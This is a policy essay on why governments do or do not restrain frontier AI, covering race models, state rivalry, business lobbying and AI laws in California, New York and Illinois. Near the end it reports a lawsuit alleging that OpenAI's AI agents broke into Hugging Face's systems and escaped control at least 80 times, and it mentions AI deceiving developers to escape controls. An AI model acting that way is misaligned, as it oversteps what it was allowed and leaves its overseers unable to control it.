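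A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection to *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that economic incentives work slowly, so people were more likely to lose control of their government through a coup or propaganda campaign that used AI. Drago and Laine replied that coups become easier once people no longer matter economically. That seems right, but it means the curse is more a condition that worsens other dangers than a danger that would arrive first.

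Researchers disagree about whether the resource curse exists. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argues that earlier studies confused the effects of oil with those of other lasting differences between countries. A country with weak institutions, for example, may come to rely on oil because no other industry succeeds there. The paper compares countries with their own past, using data back to 1800, and finds no sign that resources made democracy less likely. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) re-examines the same data and agrees that this might hold before the 1970s, but finds a pronounced curse after about 1980. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a literature review, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

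Oil does not always make people poor. *Position* goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine are more careful, and cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its citizens became rich. The main host of frontier AI companies is also an established democracy, so a similar outcome is at least possible there.

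Andersen and Ross's explanation for the change around 1980 weakens the case for using oil states to predict that governments will obey AI companies. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized control of the industry and kept the money. They became less accountable to their citizens but much stronger in relation to the companies, which could not take the oil with them when they left.

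## How rivalry between states differs from business influence

A government that no company could pressure might still refuse to limit AI because it expects a rival state to carry on and take the lead. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics. It is a version of the security dilemma, in which a state arms itself to feel safe, its rivals see a threat and arm too, and all of them end up in more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states can count a rival's planes and missiles but can't count its AI capability, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

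### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

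The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

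If two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 start at complete safety, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each gains by cutting safety. A cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.005. As both teams cut safety, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.5, the gain from another cut of 0.01 has fallen to 0.005, which equals the expected loss, so both teams stop there.

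The chance of disaster is now 50%, but neither team has gained an advantage by taking the risk. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it did when both were completely safe.

With *n* teams, the safety level they settle on is µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

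| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities raises it too. A team that knows it is weak can win only by being reckless. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its own precautions to stay in front. Its safety level is then its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the level is zero when the top teams are tied.

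The percentages depend on the chosen µ and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that every precaution slows development. If either assumption is wrong, the pressure to skip precautions is weaker.

### When the players are governments

The teams in this model build AI and choose their own precautions, but a government usually sets rules for the companies that build AI, and those companies decide how to comply and whether to do more. A strict rule can improve safety considerably, but a rule that only requires companies to publish documents may have little effect on safety or on how fast they develop AI.

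Unlike a competing team, a government can also bind all the companies in its territory at once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what that research can handle. Either firm may worry that slowing down alone would hand profits to the other. A national speed limit would remove that worry if both firms were in the same country, but not if one were abroad. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging five teams into two national projects would lower the risk from 80% to 50%. Common national rules would also lower the risk, but by less, because the companies would remain separate.

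Other models leave out companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real contest may include private companies and smaller states. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it excludes business influence from the explanation.

Governments may also judge a disaster to be far worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams do so only when enmity is low, and at full enmity they consider the two equally bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of disaster exceed the value of winning, so even bitter enemies can fear disaster more than defeat. States in their model either race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which carries none.

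A much simpler version shows why the severity of a disaster matters. Suppose two equally capable states value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 0. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it always wins. The table gives the average result for one state, depending on how bad it thinks a disaster would be.

| | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
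| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If the harm from a disaster equals the value of victory, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states race and get a payoff of 0.28 each, where victory is worth 1, although they could have had 0.50 each by pausing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is four times the value of victory, a state that trusts its rival to pause does better by pausing too. But it should still race against a rival that races, because pausing alone would not prevent a disaster caused by the rival. This is a trust dilemma, and it replaces the prisoner's dilemma once the harm reaches about 2.3 times the value of victory.

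In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win, so a high enough cost can make it sensible to pause alone. They also find that a state far ahead may pause while a weaker rival races to catch up, and that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should see the race as a trust dilemma. That case assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would let its owner overpower any other military. If so, a state that lost control of its own system would be in mortal danger, and rivals would have reason to attack the data centres of a state building superintelligence before it finished. They conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence and set up ways to check that both comply.

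The argument is sound for governments that accept its assumptions, but many don't. A president who dismisses the worst predictions as a hoax, as Trump has, will decide whether to race as if those predictions were false. Governments may also misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, but if American officials believe it is, they have as much reason to race as if it were true.

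### Losing ground and losing investment

States also compete for investment from companies. If a strict rule leads an AI company to build its next data centre in Texas instead of California, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the United States loses nothing to China. This competition is a form of structural power because it works through a government's need for investment. It occurs between close allies as readily as between enemies. A race for security, by contrast, would continue even if companies could not move.

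*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formula that helps to separate rivalry between states from business influence. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Suppose that ψ is 1 and a limit on training would reduce a state's capability by 10 units. The state's security falls by 10 if it adopts the limit alone, but stays the same if its rival also loses 10 units.

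A government that wants only the investment has a ψ of zero. It would lose the benefit of those 10 units in both cases, though the loss might be smaller under a shared limit because companies would have fewer places to go. A government's response to an enforceable offer of matching limits would therefore be evidence of its motive, since one that fears its rival should be interested, while one that fears a slump should look for a reason to decline.

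Companies often combine arguments about investment with arguments about rivalry between states. In a 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas if the country failed to meet their energy needs, and it presented this as a risk to American technological leadership. An official who acted on the warning could have been worried about losing investment, falling behind rival countries, or both.

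### Does deregulation buy security?

The race is a good reason to avoid restraint only if avoiding restraint makes a country safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes that it does. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that developing AI months sooner adds more to national security than safety rules could. This belief assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than danger.

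On the first point, Abiri cites a public site where people vote on competing models' answers. On that site, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Methods spread through published research, freely downloadable models, theft and researchers who change jobs. The figures are nearly two years old, and a popularity vote can hide differences on hard tasks, but methods spread in these ways whatever any one ranking shows.

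The evidence on how much rules slow developers is weaker. Abiri notes that the median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. That suggests a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but review still took months. Abiri also rebuts the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, pointing out that a mandatory security assessment held back the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot for about six months. The same example shows that checks before release can cause long delays, although most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks.

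Abiri's third objection is that winning the race may not make a country safer. A country that develops AI without safeguards may soon face the same technology in the hands of its enemies, who could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The winner would also suffer if the systems became powerful enough to escape control. Because every country can cite its rivals as a reason to deregulate, all of them may do so and end up less secure.

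Supporters of racing reply that even a short lead could be enough if it came at the right moment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner complete dominance over countries without it, and Abiri concedes that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. Others argue that democracies must arrive first to shape how the world uses the technology, or that only researchers working with the most advanced models can learn to make them safe. A larger lead could also allow the leader to take more precautions, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

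A lead of a few months matters more if AI improves suddenly. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a lead would bring military dominance only if superintelligence arrived abruptly and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to respond. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons. A lead gained by dropping precautions makes a country safer only if the government later uses that lead to take precautions, which companies and officials would again have reasons to put off.

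The dispute matters most for strict restraints, such as a halt to training. A halt is meant to slow companies, so Abiri's argument that good rules barely slow them doesn't help to defend it. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), republished in Business Standard, offers better support by arguing that slowing American development would slow China's too. That is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies advance by copying American ones, though an American slowdown would not stop them from catching up. Disclosure rules take companies so little time that the race is almost no reason to oppose them.

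### Why American policy fits both explanations

The United States has few binding limits on frontier AI. Either companies' great influence over the government or the government's fear of China could explain this, so the lack of limits cannot show which of them was at work. Social scientists call this an identification problem.

Rivalry between states is harder to separate from business influence here because companies use the race as a lobbying argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that urged Californians to oppose a 2024 bill on safety testing on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Politicians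 of both parties make similar appeals. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on beating China through innovation instead of "European style regulations", and the Democrat Chuck Schumer on the consequences of falling behind.

The argument that the United States must compete with China can support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position also suits the company's commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia would gain Chinese customers. Both companies may still be sincere, and a self-interested argument can be correct. But an official who repeats the argument may be responding to the rivalry itself, to lobbying, or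 to lobbying that made the rivalry seem more urgent.

Rivalry and business influence can also strengthen each other. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on research in international political economy to argue that states often rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, because the companies add to national power. The American government, for example, benefited from the surveillance that American internet companies made possible. On this view, a company becomes harder to regulate as its country's rivalry with others grows, even if it doesn't lobby more.

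### A decision rule, as an illustration

A simple rule makes it easier to say what each explanation predicts. It is an illustration, not a formula that any government uses. A government restrains AI when:

**harm avoided > lost growth and revenue + political cost imposed by firms + ground lost to rivals**

Harm here means whatever officials believe restraint would prevent. Business has structural power because governments could lose growth and revenue if they restrain AI. The political risk to officials comes from business's instrumental power, such as the threat of a well-funded campaign against a politician.

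Suppose officials considering restraint score the harm avoided at 10, lost growth at 4, political damage from lobbying at 3 and ground lost to China at 5. The drawbacks add up to 12, so the government does nothing. If any one of the three were removed, the total would fall below 10 and the government would act. In this example, the economy, the lobbyists and China each prevented restraint, and none of them can be singled out as the real cause.

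Another government might see the same harm of 10 but put lost growth at 2, political damage at 1 and falling behind a rival at 12. It also does nothing, and its ministers may give the same speeches. A reliable agreement with its rival would change its policy, but banning every lobbyist would not.

Real officials do not measure growth and military risk on one scale, and the terms of the rule are not independent, because a rival can affect both sides of it. Restraint at home prevents less harm if the rival's AI could cause a global disaster anyway, as with the state that paused alone in the earlier example.

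### Observations that would separate the terms

We can tell the explanations apart only when they predict different decisions. The middle columns of this table show what a government would probably do if one downside mattered much more than the others.

| Observation | Lost growth and revenue | Political cost imposed by firms | Ground lost to rivals | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firms ask for restraint | Refuses, since investment would still fall | Agrees | Refuses | White House, September 2026 |
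| A sale earns money but helps a rival | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it | AI chips for China |
| The host has no chance of leading | Avoids strict limits if it wants investment | Depends on local lobbying | Restrains, having no lead to lose | Britain and the European Union |
| A rule is irrelevant to the race | Accepts it if it is cheap | Resists it if firms object | Accepts it | State disclosure laws and the federal attempt to override state AI laws |
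| Business lobbies are weak | Avoids strict limits | Restrains | Avoids strict limits | China |

No row completely isolates one term. Companies rarely agree with each other, so a government that grants a request from some of them can still face opposition from others. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but other companies and investors stood to lose from one. If the government refused a slowdown, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it does whatever those three companies want. It would not show that China was the reason, because a government that feared an economic slump would be expected to refuse too.

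The row on sales is a better test for rivalry, since the government has to give up money to deny something to its rival. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that China is less of a threat if its AI runs on American chips than if it learns to make its own. An official who believes this could allow the sales for security reasons. Whether the decision reflects rivalry or business influence then depends on whether the belief is reasonable and whether the official held it before the sellers began to promote it.

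Countries that can't lead in AI may still want an ally to win the race, and they may fear upsetting Washington if they restrain American companies. China's business lobbies are weak, but its government still needs economic growth. These cases can rule out some strong claims, such as that lobbying is always necessary for weak regulation, but they are less useful for measuring how much each factor matters.

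### Why officials' own explanations are weak evidence

A government's stated reasons don't reliably show whether it acted out of rivalry with China or because of business influence. Politicians who really do fear China will say so, but those who fear donors or a falling stock market have good reason to say the same thing, because national security sounds more respectable and few opponents want to argue against it.

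A decision in May 2026 shows the difficulty of separating rivalry from business influence. Trump postponed an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken with Trump shortly before the decision.

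That timing suggests business influence mattered, and Semafor's sources said the three had persuaded the White House to call off the order. The three reportedly succeeded because they could appeal to officials who already favoured faster development. OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was divided. Fear of voters does not explain the decision well, since Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that much of Trump's own movement favoured AI regulation. A dislike of regulation, pressure from allies and concern about China could all have contributed, and the anonymous sources had their own reasons for stressing one over another.

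Officials' private statements are somewhat more informative than their public ones, because they gain less by making them. Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence still. Transformer reports that officials under President Biden repeatedly brought up China in background interviews with reporters, and the same administration restricted chip exports that American companies wanted to sell. Some businesses, including Anthropic, also supported those restrictions. Even so, a government's concern about a rival is more credible when it accepts lost sales to hold that rival back than when it mentions the rival only while rejecting a rule its companies dislike.

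## California, New York and Illinois: regulating an industry that pays taxes

American states are a useful test because they don't compete with China for military power. If a governor declines to restrain AI companies, the more likely reasons are fear of losing investment, lobbying or doubts about the measure. California matters most because it is home to most of the leading American laboratories and has the most to lose.

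The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The article puts this at about 90% of the national total, but also at three times what all other states, including New York and Illinois, received together, which would be closer to 75%.

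### How stock pay reaches the state budget

California gains from the boom mainly through personal income tax. Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, which arrive in instalments, often monthly or quarterly. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives the legislature nonpartisan budget advice, explains that each instalment counts as ordinary income, valued at that day's share price. The employer typically sells some of the shares immediately to pay the employee's state and federal tax in advance, which is called withholding.

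Suppose an engineer in California receives 100 shares every quarter and the state takes 10% of their value in tax. At $200 a share, the quarter's shares are worth $20,000 and the state collects $2,000. If the price rises to $300, the state collects $3,000, even though the engineer does the same work and the company has hired nobody. If the price falls to $100, the state collects $1,000.

In December 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) estimated that stock pay at ten large technology companies supplied about 13% of the state's income tax withholding, or roughly $14 billion a year. That pay accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding during 2026. Its share of withholding was around 5% in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026).

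The 13% figure overstates California's dependence on frontier AI companies. It is a share of withholding, which brings in about 70% of the state's personal income tax, so stock pay supplies about 9% of that tax. The $14 billion is 4% of a $352 billion budget. Most of the companies counted don't build frontier models. The previous year's count, as CalMatters describes it, included Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel and PayPal as well as Google and Meta. The 2026 figure leaves out Anthropic, which had only just gone public.

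But the same figure understates how much California depends on the stock market. People also owe income tax when they sell shares at a profit, and the state's May budget revision estimated that residents made $287 billion in capital gains in 2025. Taxed at 10%, those gains would bring in about $29 billion, twice as much as the tax on stock pay, though many of them were unrelated to AI. Withholding also seems to follow the market for reasons analysts can't fully explain. In the last quarter of 2022, after share prices had dropped, withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier, even though employment and wages were largely flat. Stock pay explained only a small part of the fall.

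Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, the largest in history, brought California about $1 billion in one-time withholding. That is half of the $2 billion deficit projected for the next fiscal year, but less than 0.3% of the budget. Facebook's 2012 offering brought in $1.3 billion when the company was worth only $104 billion, according to *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Facebook's employees owed tax on years of accumulated shares once the company went public. Many employees of newer companies pay tax as they receive each instalment of shares, so the state has collected much of the money before the offering. Shareholders can also borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which postpones the tax on their gains. High share prices year after year therefore matter more to California than any single offering.

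### What a crash would cost

Newsom's last budget as governor of California relied on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health services, according to Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) warns that the stock market looks like a speculative bubble. If share prices crash during 2027, the office expects annual deficits of more than $30 billion, which the state's reserves and borrowing could not cover. Yu puts the 2028–29 deficit in that scenario at $35 billion, about a tenth of the current budget.

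AI would account for only part of that. Even without a crash, the analysts expect deficits of about $15 billion a year from 2028–29, because the state has committed to spend more than it collects. A crash would add another $15–20 billion. The difference between boom and crash is larger, because the analysts had already lowered their main forecast to allow for a weaker market.

Gaps of this size are still painful for a politician to close. The Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026) reports that Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, said closing even a $15 billion gap would be similar to cancelling every voluntary expansion of services outside education since 2019. The state's finance department replied that revenue was still surging and that the June budget had been projected to balance for two years.

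The industry uses this dependence, a source of structural power, as an argument in its lobbying. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by technology companies, told CalMatters that "California's social safety net depends on a healthy tech industry". The argument has some force against a halt to training but very little against a disclosure law. Leaving companies alone also wouldn't be enough to protect California from a crash, because investors may lose faith in AI for reasons unrelated to the state.

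### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill much stricter than any state's current law. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely.

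The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Nor could they have used such a model internally for anything other than training, testing or complying with the law. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

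If a violation hurt people, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply. SB 1047 therefore reached the third rung of restraint, limits on release. It also set conditions on training but did not cap how much or how fast a company could train.

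Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might need to act alone. He did not mention tax revenue or China.

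In a response published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's later decision is a better reason to doubt that he vetoed the bill because it focused on large models. Exactly one year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and focuses even more narrowly on the biggest developers, reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The biggest change was that the law required less of them. In Newsom's defence, he had by then received the expert report on frontier AI that he wanted, and a crude threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires documents.

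ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that many AI developers spent the year before the veto lobbying against the bill alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, argued that it would "kill California tech". Google thanked Newsom after the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fear of losing investment, successful lobbying and honest disagreement would each explain the veto. Rivalry with China is a less likely cause. Some opponents raised it, but Newsom left it out of his veto message, where it would have been a respectable argument to use if it had persuaded him.

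### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house. The law protects safety staff who report dangers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

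SB 53 drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the checks on buyers of computing power and the board that would have overseen the rules. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final version left them out after the Assembly's amendments of September 5, 2025 (California Legislature, 2025). A developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

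The duty to follow a published framework is the strongest part of what remains, because it turns a company's voluntary promises into legal obligations. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by launching a high-risk model without following its own safety commitments. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can relax it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

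While the bill was under negotiation, OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice, according to Fortune (2025). The final law contains a much narrower provision. California may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter, and a company that breaks the federal rule also breaks California's. The gap between OpenAI's request and the final law suggests that lobbying by one large company did not settle the terms.

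### OpenAI's promise to stay

In 2025, California faced the possibility that OpenAI would leave. The company began as a nonprofit, and to reorganise its business arm it had to satisfy the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* relays a report that executives had discussed moving out of the state if regulators blocked the plan, with $19 billion of funding at risk. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and Bisnow noted that it had signed leases for about 800,000 square feet of offices.

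Moving to another state would not have ended Bonta's authority over what OpenAI had built in San Francisco, because California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. SB 53 doesn't depend on where a developer has its headquarters either. The main threat to the state was that OpenAI might move its employees, because income tax depends on where people live and work. That would have hurt OpenAI too, since researchers who preferred to stay could have joined a rival nearby.

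On October 27, 2025, Bonta agreed not to object to the reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's undertaking to keep its headquarters in California, with a large exception for the company's mission and its directors' legal duties. If OpenAI decided to move on those grounds, it would have to give 21 days' notice. The document's opening passages mention thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits and future tax revenue. They also anticipate more hiring in the state, but the numbered commitments set no target for it, so California has no firm promise about the employees who pay the tax.

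The agreement also confirms that OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and requires the company to tell Bonta before materially changing that power. The state gets notice of such changes, but OpenAI's own committee decides when to act. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal had many gaps.

OpenAI got its reorganisation after reports that it might leave California, but Bonta may have been willing to approve a revised plan anyway. The reports clearly did not win the company lasting goodwill, and nobody outside the talks can say which concessions they produced.

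### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, a little over a year after the agreement, Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this led its AI agents to break into Hugging Face's systems in July. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta also says OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered a subpoena mostly with public material.

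Neither of those general laws was written for AI. SB 53 fits the break-in awkwardly because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in more easily, since its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls around it. It too required a greater risk of critical harm, but it did not require that anyone had been hurt.

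The state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If the court counted each of those 80 occasions as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. If it counted each misled user instead, the total could be enormous.

The order Bonta wants matters more than the fines. It would make OpenAI monitor its agents, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits from practices the court found unlawful. It would set conditions on how a company develops its models before release, more than any of the three states' laws does. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem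 every major laboratory had found. No court has tested the allegations yet, so the suit is so far only an attempt at restraint.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's attorney general, who described Florida's suit as the first by a state, accused the company of concealing risks to children. California, which earns the most from AI companies, has thus brought the case closest to frontier model development. Still, its attorney general is elected separately from the governor and doesn't have to balance the budget. A governor who had to replace $14 billion in tax might have been more cautious.

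### Two states with less to lose

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties by 90%, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

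No leading AI laboratory has its headquarters in New York. New York City collected $60 million from Anthropic's share offering, a small fraction of what California got. The state still has a stake in the AI boom, because Wall Street pays much of its income tax and would suffer in a crash. But its governor removed the same kind of clause that Newsom had vetoed, even though New York had far less reason than California to fear that a particular laboratory would leave.

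Illinois went slightly further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was the first state law to require annual outside audits. Illinois has no frontier laboratory to lose, and most of the companies that will pay for the audits are Californian.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Signed, 2025 | Signed after changes, 2025 | Signed, 2026 |
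| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Removed | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

### Does more dependence mean less regulation?

In its simplest form, the claim is wrong. California depends on AI companies more than any other state, yet it passed what the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the first frontier AI law. It also became more active as its dependence grew:

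| Year | Stock pay as a share of California's income tax withholding | Action towards frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 10% | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 2025 | About 10% | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 2026 | About 13% | Bonta sues OpenAI |

The share was about the same when Newsom vetoed the first bill as when he signed the second, so a change in dependence can't explain his decisions. The difference between the bills explains them much better. Nor does this show that dependence makes a state stricter, because AI became more capable over these years and caused a serious incident, which gave officials more harm to prevent.

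A less flattering reading of California's record is that dependence allows regulation but limits how strict it can be. On this reading, a state can demand documents from companies that fund its health services as long as it never delays their products. California has enacted only the least burdensome kind of restraint, and its governor stopped the one bill that could have kept a model off the market. The lawsuit fits this reading less well than the laws do, and a court order imposing conditions on OpenAI's testing would be an exception to it.

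New York is the main problem for the idea of a ceiling. If tax revenue explained why California gave up the ban on risky releases, New York should have been freer to keep its own. A more likely explanation is something the two states had in common, such as lobbying by the same companies, a wish for matching rules, or officials' doubts about judging "unreasonable risk" in advance. Dependence might still have been enough to stop SB 1047 in California even if something else weakened New York's bill, but comparing the two states gives no reason to think so.

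Illinois had the least to lose of the three states and passed the strictest law, but this supports the claim less than it seems to. The Illinois law adds only an audit requirement, backed by the same $1 million penalty. Illinois also acted last, when it could build on two existing laws and worry about AI had grown. California's legislature had voted for annual audits two years earlier, despite the state's dependence on the AI industry.

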